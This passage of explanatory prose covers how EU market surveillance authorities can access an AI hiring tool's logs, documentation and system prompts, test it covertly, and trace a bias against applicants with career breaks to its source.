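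Under Article 21, the provider must give an authority access to these logs on a reasoned request, as far as the provider controls them. It may not control the cloud firm's records of precision and engine versions, but the written agreement between the two companies could require the cloud firm to keep these records and hand them over. Settings and server numbers are mostly not personal data, so the provider could keep them much longer than the applicants' details.

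Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training and testing, where appropriate through an API or other remote tools. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. It is unclear which rule applies to a system prompt, which is plain text but controls the software much as code does. The provider can resolve this by including the prompt's full wording in its technical documentation. Authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, which weakens the argument for withholding prompts from them.

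An authority can gather its own evidence instead of relying on what the provider sends. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets it acquire product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets it use this power remotely. An inspector could presumably open an account as an employer, upload invented CVs and run a probe test that the provider wouldn't recognise.

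Suppose the inspector finds in September 2028 that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks. This shows that there is a problem, but not what caused it. The first assessment may have missed it, an engineer may have introduced it in the spring, or the cloud firm may have caused it by changing the precision the week before. If the documentation includes reference answers and the hashes of the assessed files, the inspector can start to work out which explanation is right. Without them, the authority can still order the company to correct the tool, but the company, the cloud firm and the employer may blame one another.
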